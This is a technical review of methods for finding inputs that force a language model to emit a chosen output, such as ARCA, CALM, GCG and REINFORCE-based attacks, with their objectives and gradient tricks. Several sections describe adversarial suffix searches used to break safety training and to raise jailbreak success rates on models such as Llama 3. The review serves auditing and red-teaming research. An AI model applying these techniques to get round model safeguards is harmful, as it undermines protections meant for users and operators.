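# Finding an input that makes a language model produce a chosen output: search methods, objectives and measures of set coverage

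## The task and the terms it needs

In this task, a researcher chooses an output and then searches for an input text that makes a language model produce it, without changing the model's weights. The chosen output may be one string, such as the number 314, or any entry on a list, such as the names of the 100 US senators. This report calls the model the target model, the string the target output, and the list the target set.

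Two studies that used the senators' names relied on very different methods. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARCA, an algorithm that replaces the pieces of an input one at a time with help from the target model's gradients. *CALM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second language model, the auditor model, to write the inputs, and the auditor learns only from the target model's replies. Both papers call their work auditing, meaning a systematic search for bad behaviour in a model, ideally before the public uses it.

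### From tokens to text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits a string into tokens and converts them into a sequence of these numbers. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate longer text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

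The probability of a whole string is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed after the tokens before it. Researchers nearly always take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For an input $x$ and an output $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$,

$$\log p(o \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(o_i \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}).$$

Suppose that after some input a model gives "Rick" a probability of 0.4, and after "Rick" it gives "Scott" a probability of 0.5. The full name then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and its log-probability is −0.92 − 0.69 = −1.61. The token-forcing loss, which most of the searches are designed to reduce, is the negative of this log-probability, or 1.61.

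There are several ways to pick the next token, and the choice matters a good deal here. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step:

$$o_i = \underset{v \in \mathcal{V}}{\arg\max}\; p(v \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}).$$

Each input then gives one output, so Jones and colleagues can write the process as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs. Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable string. In the example, the model gives "Rick Scott" a probability of only 0.2, but greedy decoding produces it as long as no other first token has a probability above 0.4 and no other second token has one above 0.5. A different name with token probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 would be more probable overall, at 0.27, but greedy decoding would not produce it because its first token is less probable than "Rick".

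The alternative is sampling, where the program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, usually after discarding the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Zheng and colleagues assume that the target model samples, and write $o \sim f(\cdot \mid x)$ for a reply drawn at random. Under sampling, the same input can succeed on one try and fail on the next, so its success has to be described by how often it works.

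The input can also vary in ways the notation doesn't show, because chat services usually put their own text around the user's words, in particular a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator). In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-13B-chat, an open model from Meta, for a random string of four digits. The model always answered 4529 under the default system prompt, 8273 under a marketing-themed one and 2341 under a Shakespearean one, though none of these prompts concerned numbers. So $f$ describes the weights together with the decoding rule and the surrounding text, and a result found in one setting may not hold in another.

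### The task stated formally

For a single target output $o^*$, the task is to find an input $x$ of $m$ tokens with

$$f(x) = o^*.$$

For a target set $S$, it is to find an $x$ such that $f(x)$ contains some member of $S$.

Jones and colleagues treat the first version as a special case of a wider problem. They maximise a score $\phi(x, o)$ over pairs of input and output, subject to $f(x) = o$. The score can reward a property, such as the input being French and the output English, or it can be 1 when $o = o^*$ and 0 otherwise, which gives the single-target task. Their senators experiment consists of 100 such single-target tasks, one per name, with five random starts each. The output must match the target exactly, but ARCA's $f$ stops after $n$ tokens, the length of the target, so anything the model would have written next is not checked.

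CALM's version is looser because it rewards the auditor model if any name from the set appears anywhere in the reply. An input that elicits the same senator every time fully meets this criterion, whereas ARCA's version would count each of the other 99 names as a failure. Both papers report success at eliciting senators' names, but their figures measure different things.

A more general form comes from Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software framework that puts many of these search methods under one interface. The searched-for tokens $t$ sit inside a template, with fixed text $p_i$ before them and fixed text $s_i$ after them:

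$$t^* = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(p_i \oplus t \oplus s_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the target model, $y_i$ is the target output, $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that measures how far the model is from producing that output, and $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. The found tokens are the whole input when $p_i$ and $s_i$ are empty, and they follow a request when $p_i$ contains one. When the loss is summed over many templates, the same tokens have to work in many contexts.

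The set $\mathcal{T}$ holds the permitted inputs. It may cap their length or restrict their vocabulary. Jones and colleagues ran the senators experiment once with all tokens allowed and once with lowercase tokens only, because many nonsensical completions are lists of capitalised words. Even with a cap of three tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 1.25 × 10¹⁴ different inputs of that length. Very few of them may produce a given name, and because tokens are discrete, a search can't adjust one slightly in the right direction.

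### Two meanings of "suffix"

The word "suffix" is a real nuisance in this literature, because some papers use it for the input and others for the output.

In the first sense, a suffix is a sequence of tokens appended to a fixed request. This usage comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient-based search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Gubri and colleagues use the term the same way. They append an odd-looking suffix to an ordinary request for a random three-digit string to make one particular model answer 314.

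In the second sense the suffix is the continuation that the model produces. When Jones and colleagues list "generate specific suffixes" among their tasks, they mean that the model should produce a senator's name, and the tokens they search for are the prompt in front of it. CALM's "inverse suffix generation" inherits this meaning, since the name is known and the work consists in going back from it to an input. But Zheng and colleagues also describe the auditor model as creating suffixes that evoke names, which slides back towards the first sense. (In Ben-Tov and Sharif's formula, to make matters worse, the suffix $s_i$ is the fixed text *after* the searched-for tokens.)

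In this report, *learned suffix* means the input tokens that a search finds, whether they follow a request or stand alone. Tokens that stand alone are not literally a suffix, but the report uses the same term for both cases. *Target output* means the text that the model has to produce.

### What the searcher can see

White-box access means access to the target model's weights, and therefore to gradients, which indicate how the loss would respond to a small change in each part of the input. An input of 20 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million single-token replacements, and testing each one takes a run of the model. With gradients, one forward and one backward pass give a rough estimate of how each replacement would change the loss, so the search can run the model on only the promising ones. ARCA, GCG and related methods all depend on this reduction in computation.

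Some searchers can see token probabilities but not gradients. They can still tell that one failed input came closer than another if it made the target output more likely, say one in a thousand instead of one in a million. Each such comparison requires a query to the model.

Under plain black-box access, a searcher sees only the text that comes back. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) describes an attacker who can submit any prompt and read the response, but does not know whether the service uses top-k or top-p sampling. The service may also add its own examples to the prompt before the model receives it. With this access, a searcher cannot tell which of two failed inputs came closer to producing the chosen output.

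A search method and the rule that scores its candidates can require different access to the model, so Ben-Tov and Sharif list the two sets of requirements separately. A random search over tokens needs no gradients, but if it ranks candidates by the log-probability of the target output, it still needs the model's probabilities. CALM needs neither gradients nor probabilities, because its reward depends only on whether a name appears in the reply. A searcher can also take gradients or scores from an open model, called a proxy model, and hope for transfer, meaning that an input found on one model produces the same output on another.

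### Why not just ask for the string?

A user can make a chat model write "Rick Scott" by typing "repeat after me: Rick Scott". This works for nearly any string, so it reveals nothing about the particular one. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) use this point to object to a definition that counts a training text as memorised if some prompt elicits it, because a model that is good at repeating would then have memorised everything. The interesting searches exclude prompts that have the model copy the output, and researchers run them for different reasons.

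ARCA and CALM are meant to find errors and unwanted associations. With ARCA, Jones and colleagues found that GPT-2 continues "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who had held that office but no longer did. A human tester would have had to think of these phrases, whereas the search needs only the politician's name. This helps with finding rare or counterintuitive behaviour, but Jones and colleagues concede that the plain search often returns gibberish. To get readable inputs, they added a term for fluency and fixed the opening words by hand. An auditor probably learns more from "Oklahoma Senator" than from a string nobody would type.

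Unreadable inputs are acceptable when the aim is to test the search algorithm. A list of names suits this purpose because a program can check every answer without human judgement, and Jones and colleagues describe their success rates as tests of the optimizer. Ben-Tov and Sharif run a similar test on 14 methods. They give each method the same compute limit to make the model produce a fixed response, then rank the methods by the lowest loss each one reaches.

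Gubri and colleagues searched for inputs that identify a model. A developer may suspect that somebody else's application runs on its model in breach of the licence, but can only chat with the application. Asking the application which model it uses is unreliable. Mixtral-8x7B, from the French company Mistral, answered that it was a chatbot from Meta's research laboratory, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that it was Claude when given a false system prompt. Naturally occurring quirks did not distinguish models well either, since three different models always gave "1234" as their random four-digit string. But the developer has white-box access to its own model, so it can search there for a suffix that forces an arbitrary answer such as 314, then send the same text to the application. The method detected the right model more than 95% of the time after a single exchange, with a false alarm rate below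 0.2%. It requires a suffix that does not transfer to other models, whereas transfer is useful in most other searches.

Schwarzschild and colleagues use the search to measure memorisation. They look for the shortest input $x^*$ that makes the model produce a training text $y$ exactly under greedy decoding, and compute the ratio

$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where the bars count tokens. If the ratio is above 1, the input is shorter than the text, and they conclude that the model must hold the rest in its weights. In one case two learned tokens, added to a request for a famous quote, were enough to make Llama-2-7B-chat produce a particular 16-word quotation. Texts that appeared online only after training did not compress in this way. The inference has a gap, which the paper acknowledges in a footnote: "count from 1 to 1000" is a short prompt with a very long output, and it works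 because the model can count. The search is also only approximate, so the true shortest input may be shorter than the one it finds. A high ratio is therefore better evidence of memorisation than a low ratio is of its absence.

### Two lines of descent

The older line of work began with text classifiers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used one gradient computation to estimate the effect of every possible character swap, and found that changing one letter could move a news story from the class "World" to "Sci/Tech". *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to sequences of tokens that work on any input. Placing the word "nobody" before the second sentence of a pair made a model label 99.43% of valid inferences as contradictions. The paper also tested text generation with GPT-2, but targeted a type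 of content rather than a fixed string, because no single string could grammatically continue every input. AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues, refined the token search in 2020, and ARCA and GCG followed in 2023. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe GCG as a subtle modification of AutoPrompt. The second line of work trains a model to write the prompts. In 2022 Perez and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write prompts that led to toxic completions, which they identified with a classifier. Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues published in 2024, added a reward for diversity among the prompts (red teaming means testing a system by attacking it). CALM instead rewards the auditor model for individual tokens it has rarely used. Zheng and colleagues took their baselines from this second line, but their task, eliciting specific names, came from ARCA.

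## What the search maximises

The simplest objective for a single target output is exact match, $\mathbf{1}[f(x) = o^*]$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It matches the goal but gives a search almost no guidance. Nearly every input scores 0, so replacing one token of a random input usually leaves the score at 0. Gradients don't help either, because greedy decoding depends only on which token ranks first at each step. A small change in the probabilities usually leaves the same token first, so the score is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps.

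Jones and colleagues replace the condition $f(x) = o$ with a term that varies smoothly. ARCA maximises

$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x),$$

where $\phi$ is the auditing objective and $\lambda$ is a weight that the researcher chooses. With a fixed target output, $\phi$ is constant, and what remains is to maximise $\log p(o^* \mid x)$, or equivalently to minimise the token-forcing loss. A replacement that makes the target more probable now counts as progress, even if greedy decoding returns the same wrong text before and after. Exact match survives as the stopping test, since ARCA checks after each replacement whether $f(x) = o$.

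The weight $\lambda$ matters when the search changes output tokens as well as input tokens. The search could then find a pair that scores well on $\phi$ but whose output the model would never produce from that input, and a larger $\lambda$ discourages this. One could instead change only the input and score $\phi(x, f(x))$. Jones and colleagues decided against this because the output would then change only indirectly, which gives the search little signal when the behaviour is rare.

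### When a low loss guarantees success

A high enough probability guarantees that greedy decoding succeeds. Because a string's probability is a product of numbers no greater than 1, none of its tokens can be less probable than the whole string. If $p(o^* \mid x)$ is above 0.5, every target token has more than half of the probability at its step. No rival can match it, and greedy decoding picks the whole string. In terms of the loss, the guarantee holds below $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. (Jones and colleagues write "at least 0.5", but at exactly 0.5 a rival could tie.)

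This requirement is strict for long targets. Meeting it takes a probability of about 0.79 per token for a three-token target and about 0.97 per token for a 20-token target. Greedy decoding can produce the target at much lower probabilities, as in the earlier example of "Rick Scott" at 0.2, and Jones and colleagues found that ARCA often succeeded well below 0.5.

Still, no lower threshold would give a general guarantee. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that this kind of failure can occur by constructing a model whose most probable string has a probability of at most one half, and in which a "trap" token diverts greedy decoding at the first step. For example, if the target's first token has a probability of 0.45 and its later tokens are certain, but the trap token has a probability of 0.55, greedy decoding chooses the trap token.

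Below the threshold, a lower loss can even go with a worse result. Take a target of two tokens and two candidate inputs:

| Input | First target token | Second target token | Probability of target | Loss | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, ranked first | 0.2, behind a rival at 0.7 | 0.18 | 1.71 | fails |
| B | 0.4, ranked first | 0.4, ranked first | 0.16 | 1.83 | succeeds |

A search that keeps the input with the lower loss keeps A and discards B, even though only B produces the chosen output. ARCA's stopping test may not prevent this, because if A and B are candidates in the same step, ARCA selects the one with the better objective value and tests only that one.

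A's first token has far more probability than it needs to be chosen under greedy decoding, and in the product this excess makes up for a second token that would not be chosen. But A is the better input when the model samples from the full distribution, since it produces the target 18% of the time and B only 16%. Log-probability is therefore the right objective for a model that samples this way, and an approximation for one that decodes greedily. Top-p sampling can reverse the order again. With p = 0.7, the program keeps only the rival token at A's second step, so A never produces the target.

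An objective that matches greedy decoding more closely would require each target token to score higher than the most likely alternative by some margin. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) uses such a criterion for a related problem, where the search adjusts continuous vectors instead of text until a model reproduces a passage from them. Greedy generation sometimes failed to reproduce the passage even when every token ranked first given the correct tokens before it. This couldn't happen in exact arithmetic, but checking the whole passage takes one long pass through the model, whereas generation takes many passes of growing length, and small numerical differences between the two can presumably reverse a near-tie. Requiring a margin makes reproduction more reliable, but fewer tokens fit into the vectors. The same problem probably affects text inputs whose target tokens score only slightly higher than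 the alternatives.

### Rewards for any name on a list

Log-probability needs a particular string. A more general formulation comes from Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, who look for the input with the highest expected utility over sampled replies:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[U(o)].$$

If the utility $U$ is 1 for the target output and 0 for anything else, then $J(x)$ is $p(o^* \mid x)$. But $U$ can also score a property that many outputs share. One of the properties Baker and colleagues use is whether the output is a well-formed sequence of brackets. They tested their method on small transformers trained on synthetic sequences, where an input matters mainly because it changes which random process the model infers behind the data. In this setting, they can draw one set of samples from the model and reuse it for any number of utilities.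 The results against GCG were mixed, and the method depends on a simple, known family of processes, which ordinary text lacks.

CALM's utility is 1 if the reply contains any name in the target set $S$:

$$r(x, o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some name in } S \text{ appears in } o, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The auditor model learns to write inputs that raise the average of this reward. An auditor that always elicits Lindsey Graham gets the same average reward as one that always elicits a senator and covers all 100 equally often. If the broader auditor misses one time in ten, its average falls to 0.9, below the narrow auditor's 1. A reply that lists five senators also gets no more reward than a reply that mentions one. CALM's bonus for rarely used input tokens does not change this. Rewarding new names would require a separate term. Zheng and colleagues measure the number of names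 covered but do not include it in the objective.

The loose reward does make the problem easier to start on. If random inputs elicited each of the 100 names about once in 10,000 queries, in separate replies, a reward for any name would arrive about once in 100 queries, compared with once in 10,000 for one particular name. Near misses get no reward, so an auditor model that almost never receives one has little to learn from.

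Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, also train a model to write inputs, but they give it one target string at a time and reward the log-probability of that string, averaged over many targets. This average favours breadth. An auditor that reaches a probability of 0.99 on one target and 0.0001 on another has a mean log-probability of −4.6. An auditor that reaches 0.1 on both has a mean of −2.3 and gets a higher reward, although it would produce the requested string far less often overall. Computing the reward requires the target model's token probabilities.

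### Keeping the target out of the input

All of these objectives also reward inputs that make the model copy the target. Jones and colleagues exclude such inputs by requiring that the input and output share no tokens.

Banning identical tokens would not be enough, because the vocabulary has separate entries for a word when it is capitalised, plural or preceded by a space. For tokens of more than three characters, ARCA's rule ignores capitals and spaces, and rejects an input token that begins with all but the last character of an output token or is itself the beginning of one. For very short tokens, it excludes only exact repeats. Jones and colleagues found that the rule agreed well with an intuitive notion of overlap, but it compares only the beginnings of tokens, so it can miss other overlaps, as in their published input "kward and", which GPT-2 completes with "awkward".

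Zheng and colleagues state no such ban for CALM, and one of their examples shows the consequence. The auditor model was instructed to ask questions about the fact that Colorado's senators are Michael Bennet and John Hickenlooper. It wrote the input "HickenlooperDemocrats slam Dems obstructionism strategy" for the target model, Llama-3-8B, which continued with a sentence in which "Colorado Gov. John Hickenlooper" criticised the Democratic Party. The surname appeared in the instruction, the input and the reply. The target model added his first name and an office he no longer held, but the reward would have been the same without that office.

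The other three examples are better. For GPT-2, the auditor's input was "Sen John McCain (R-AZ) and Sen", and the reply included Lindsey Graham, who was not named in the instruction or the input. For Dolly-2-7B, an open model, the input contained the name of a Delaware senator, and the reply named Mark Warner of Virginia. For Llama-2-7B, the input contained the word "Arkansas" and some nonsense, and the reply named John Boozman. The input did not contain Boozman's name, but the auditor's instruction had already identified him as a senator for Arkansas, so the auditor had not discovered the association. Four selected examples can't show how often CALM's successes come from copying, but they do show that its reward is as high for a copied surname as for a name that the target model supplies unprompted.

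Li and colleagues ran into copying too. Some of their training runs settled on inputs of the form "repeat after me" followed by the target. Instead of banning overlap, they train a series of auditor models, and the reward for each new one is

$$\log p(o^* \mid x) - \lambda \log q(x \mid o^*),$$

where $q$ is an average of the earlier auditors. An input that the earlier auditors would probably have written makes the second term large and loses reward. For the target "most inexhaustible source of magic", the first approach was repetition. A later auditor found "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our", which relies on the model's knowledge of the quotation. This penalty leaves room for repetition as one strategy among several, which suits researchers who want to see the whole range. It is also weaker than a ban, since a new form of copying could escape it as long as the earlier auditors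 would rarely have written it.

### Making the inputs readable

The other additions to ARCA's objective are meant to avoid gibberish. The simplest allows only lowercase tokens. Along with the lists of capitalised words, it rules out inputs such as "Oklahoma Senator", because place names and surnames normally need capitals. In the senators experiment on GPT-2, this restriction lowered ARCA's average success rate from 72% to 55% and that of AutoPrompt, an older method, from 58% to 30%. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, ARCA's rate fell from 58% to 41% and AutoPrompt's from 50% to 26%.

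The perplexity term leaves every token available but scores how natural the input is, as judged by the target model itself:

$$\phi_{\text{perp}}(x) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i=2}^{m} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The fluency score is the average log-probability of the input's own tokens, each given the ones before it, so fluent text scores closer to zero. Jones and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 for this term. Suppose one input has a target log-probability of −1 and a fluency score of −9, and another has −2.5 and −5. With $\lambda = 1$ and no fluency term, the first input scores higher. With a fluency weight of 0.5, the totals are −5.5 and −5, so the second scores higher. The search then favours an input that a person might conceivably type, even though it makes the target less probable.

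Bayes' rule gives this trade a clearer meaning. For a fixed target,

$$\log p(o^* \mid x) + \log p(x) = \log p(x \mid o^*) + \text{constant},$$

so an input that maximises the left side is the text that, according to the model, most probably came before the target. Li and colleagues include a similar fluency term, plus another that rewards variety among the inputs. They show that with equal weights of 1 the ideal auditor would draw inputs from exactly this distribution, $p(x \mid o^*)$. ARCA averages over tokens and applies its own weights, so it only approximates the idea.

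Better target models may also make the inputs more natural without any such term. When Jones and colleagues searched for inputs that lead to given online comments, the inputs they found for GPT-J were more natural than those for GPT-2, with a log-perplexity 0.6 to 5 points lower as measured with GPT-3, a larger model.

Fixing the opening words is a harder restriction. The researcher writes the first few tokens, for instance "She said" or "Did you hear that", and the search may change only the rest. This makes part of the input readable, and including a person's name can direct the search towards statements about that person. But the search has fewer tokens to change, and the result depends on a guess about which openings are interesting, the kind of guess that automated search is supposed to make less necessary.

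### Scoring sampled replies

A fixed string is the right objective when the string itself is the goal, but it works less well when it stands for a kind of reply. Research on safety training usually forces a fixed opening phrase in the hope that the model will continue in the same manner. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that raised the probability of such a phrase above 60%, but the model then continued in a completely different way, so the search failed despite the low loss.

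They propose to maximise the expected reward over the replies that the model actually gives,

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[R(o, x)],$$

where a second model, the judge, supplies the reward $R$. This has the same form as the objective of Baker and colleagues. The difficulty is to obtain a gradient, because the replies are discrete and the judge may offer nothing except a score. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, gets around this with the identity

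$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R(o)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(o)\, \nabla \log p(o \mid x)\right],$$

in which the gradient is taken with respect to a continuous version of the input tokens. The search samples some replies, scores them, and changes the input so that the good ones become more probable. To reduce noise, Geisler and colleagues subtract from each reward the average reward of the other replies. Suppose the reward is 1 for a reply that names a senator, and one reply out of four does. That reply gets a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of −1/3, so the search moves towards the first and away from the rest. If none of the four names a senator, all the weights are zero and there is no direction to follow. A small constant added to the subtracted average fixes this, and the search then moves away from all four.

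Forcing a fixed string is a special case in which the sampler always returns that string and the reward is always 1. In the general version, if the model has its own way of giving the desired kind of reply, the search can aim for that instead of a phrase written in advance. With GCG as the search method and Llama 3 8B as the target model, the judged success rate rose from 35% with the fixed phrase to 73% with the general version.

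When Geisler and colleagues added one random reply to the fixed phrase, the rate stayed at about 35%, so sampling alone did not produce this gain. The rate reached 56% when they also kept a successful reply from earlier in the search, and 73% when they then added the greedy reply. Their evaluation scores only the greedy reply, so part of the last increase may come from optimising what the evaluation measures. They acknowledge that a successful greedy reply does not imply that random replies to the same input would succeed.

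Each step of the method takes more compute, because the target model has to generate whole replies and the judge has to score them. The objective is also somewhat flat, as with exact match, because the judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1. This gave the search little guidance, so Geisler and colleagues also scored the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply. The method still needs white-box access to compute the gradient of $\log p(o \mid x)$. CALM applies the same kind of learning to the weights of its auditor model, so it needs no gradients from the target model.

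If the reply must be "John Cornyn", the token-forcing loss measures what the researcher wants, apart from the difference between sampling and greedy decoding. If any senator will do, a reward on sampled replies fits better, because no single string represents the set of senators.

### When the search fools the scorer

A search will exploit errors in whatever scores its results. Jones and colleagues used ARCA to look for harmless inputs that lead to toxic outputs, with a neural toxicity classifier in the objective. ARCA returned input-output pairs that got the intended scores from the classifier but did not show this behaviour.

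They switched to a unigram model, which scores each token separately and adds up the results. A neural classifier assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability $p_{\text{tox}}$ of being toxic, and ARCA then maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\left(1 - p_{\text{tox}}(x_i)\right) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{tox}}(o_i).$$

The classifier runs once, before the search starts, and combinations of tokens don't affect the score. The search therefore can't exploit odd combinations that confuse the classifier. But context doesn't affect the score either, so an insult made of ordinary words counts as harmless.

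Scoring tokens individually can also be misleading. Jones and colleagues used unigram scores from a language identification model to look for French inputs with English outputs. One result was "lieu chef tenant axe", which GPT-2 continues with "to the head". All four words exist in both French and English, and together they don't make a French sentence. The input satisfies the objective but isn't good evidence that the model switches languages.

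Zheng and colleagues chose an even simpler scorer for CALM's toxicity task, a public list of offensive words. They argue that a word list is transparent and harder to evade than a neural classifier, which can miss toxic text after small changes in wording. This is only partly convincing, because the task requires an input that passes as clean and an output that counts as toxic, and a word list can misjudge both. If the same list is used to judge the input, the auditor model can get a toxic input past it with a misspelling or an insinuation. On the output side, the auditor is rewarded for false alarms, such as a neutral news report that contains one listed word. The list does let a person see at once why a reply counted as toxic. CALM's test for names is just as easy to check, although copying is an obvious way to exploit it.

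Geisler and colleagues kept a neural judge in the objective and report no systematic problems in randomly chosen examples. In their GCG experiments, however, the same judge supplied the reward and scored the final results, so part of the improvement could come from replies that this judge overrates. The section on scoring discusses how reliable such judges are as final scorers. Their experiments with another search method, projected gradient descent, are a fairer test because one judge guided the search and a different one scored the results. Success still rose from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B and from 56% to 82% on the smaller Gemma 1.1 2B. The quirks of a single judge therefore can't explain all of the gains, although both judges come from the same benchmark, HarmBench, and may share some errors.

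## Searching token by token with gradients

A search that maximizes the log-probability of a fixed target output could improve the input one position at a time, a method called coordinate ascent. It would try every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keep the one that makes the target most probable, and move on to the next. With GPT-2's vocabulary, each position takes about 50,000 runs of the model, and the search has to return to every position several times because the best token in one place depends on the tokens around it. HotFlip, AutoPrompt, ARCA and GCG use gradients to avoid most of these runs.

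### One gradient for the whole vocabulary

A language model first turns each input token into a vector, called its embedding. The probabilities that come out vary smoothly with the numbers in this vector, even though only about 50,000 of the possible vectors belong to real tokens. So a gradient exists, and it gives a first-order estimate of what a replacement would do. Let $e_v$ be the embedding of token $v$, let $x_i$ be the current token at position $i$, and let $g$ be the gradient of $\log p(o^* \mid x)$ with respect to $e_{x_i}$. Replacing $x_i$ with $v$ changes the log-probability by roughly

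$$(e_v - e_{x_i})^\top g.$$

The term containing $x_i$ is the same for every candidate, so $e_v^\top g$ is enough to rank them. One forward and one backward pass give $g$, and multiplying the embedding matrix by $g$ scores every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the current token at (1, 0) and a gradient of (0.2, 0.5). The estimated gain is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for a candidate at (1, 1) and −2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.1 for a candidate at (−1, 3), so the second candidate ranks higher. But the second is about 3.6 units from the current token, while the first is 1 unit away. The gradient describes the slope at the current token, and estimates based on it get worse with distance. The ranking can therefore favour distant tokens, whose estimates are the least reliable.

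HotFlip introduced the estimate for swapping characters. AutoPrompt, as Jones and colleagues describe it, uses the estimate to rank all tokens and shortlist the $k$ best. It then runs the model on each and keeps the one with the best exact value. With $k = 32$, a position takes one gradient and 32 runs. The ranking can be quite inaccurate as long as the shortlist includes one useful replacement, but the search never tests tokens ranked below 32nd.

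### How ARCA chooses a replacement

ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) starts from random tokens and visits the positions in order. At each position, it ranks the vocabulary by a quick estimate of the objective, computes the exact objective for the top 32 tokens and inserts the best one. After each insertion, it stops if greedy decoding produces the required output and otherwise moves to the next position, for up to 50 passes through the input. For a three-token input, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, and ARCA makes at most 50 × 3 × 32 = 4,800 exact evaluations.

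"Randomized" refers to the point at which ARCA takes the gradient. AutoPrompt takes it at the current token. ARCA puts $k$ random tokens $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in the position one after another, computes a gradient for each, and scores every candidate with the average:

$$\tilde{s}_i(v) = e_v^\top \left[\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_{e_{v_j}} \log p(o^* \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, v_j, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_m)\right].$$

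Jones and colleagues use 32 random tokens and compute all the gradients in one batch. They conjecture that averaging the gradients reduces noise and improves the approximation across the whole vocabulary. Suppose the slope along one direction of the embedding space is −0.8 at the current token but 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 at three random ones. AutoPrompt uses only the slope at the current token, which may not be representative, so its ranking would prefer tokens in the negative direction. ARCA would average the three random slopes to get about 0.67, so its ranking would prefer tokens in the positive direction, which is probably right for most of the vocabulary.

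"Autoregressive" refers to a correction that only matters when the search may change the output as well. For a candidate $v$ at output position $i$, the log-probability of the whole output splits into two parts:

$$\log p(o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}, v \mid x) + \log p(o_{i+1}, \dots, o_n \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}, v).$$

The first part measures how likely $v$ is given the text before it. A single forward pass gives the exact value of this part for every $v$, because the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. In the second part, $v$ is an input for the later tokens, so its embedding affects the value and ARCA can use the averaged gradient.

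A gradient alone misses the first part. Suppose the output is currently "Rick Scott" and the search is updating "Scott". No later token depends on "Scott", so the gradient of the log-probability with respect to its embedding is zero. Ranking candidates by this gradient therefore can't separate likely surnames from absurd ones. AutoPrompt has this defect. In the search for harmless inputs with toxic outputs, where both the input and the output could change, it never found a pair that met the constraints, whereas ARCA found them reliably at all the lengths tested. The results were the same in the searches for French or German inputs with English outputs.

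When the output is fixed, as with the senators' names, ARCA never updates an output token, and the exact term has no effect on the ranking. ARCA then differs from AutoPrompt only in averaging the gradient, so the comparison of their success rates tests the effect of averaging alone.

### The senators experiment

The senators experiment compares the two methods on the names of the 100 senators in office in October 2022, with five runs per name. The success rates are averages over all the input lengths that Jones and colleagues tried.

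| Target model | Tokens allowed | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2 | lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J | any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

A third method, GBDA, never exceeded 5%. ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt is widest under the lowercase restriction. The restriction leaves fewer working inputs to find, so it probably matters more whether a good replacement makes the shortlist.

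The experiment with online comments as target outputs gave a similar result. It had 68 targets of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. All the methods failed more often than they succeeded on the three-token comments. On GPT-2, the normalised success rate, which counts only the comments that at least one run elicited, was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

ARCA and AutoPrompt used the same number of candidates and passes, but ARCA computed 32 gradients for every one AutoPrompt computed. Jones and colleagues still report that ARCA was consistently much faster. It computed the 32 gradients in parallel, and each run stopped at the first success, so early successes shortened the search. For three-token comments, ARCA took 11.5 seconds on average to return a correct input. Comparing methods by elapsed time can therefore give a different result from comparing them by amount of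 computation.

### GCG

GCG was built for research on breaking safety training, but nothing in the algorithm depends on that purpose. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, gives it a harmless fixed string. The prompts are ordinary English instructions, and the target output is "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:", German for "Here is my answer in German:". The learned suffix has 20 tokens and starts out as a row of x's. Each step goes as follows:

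1. Run the model once forwards and once backwards, which gives the gradient of the loss at all 20 positions.
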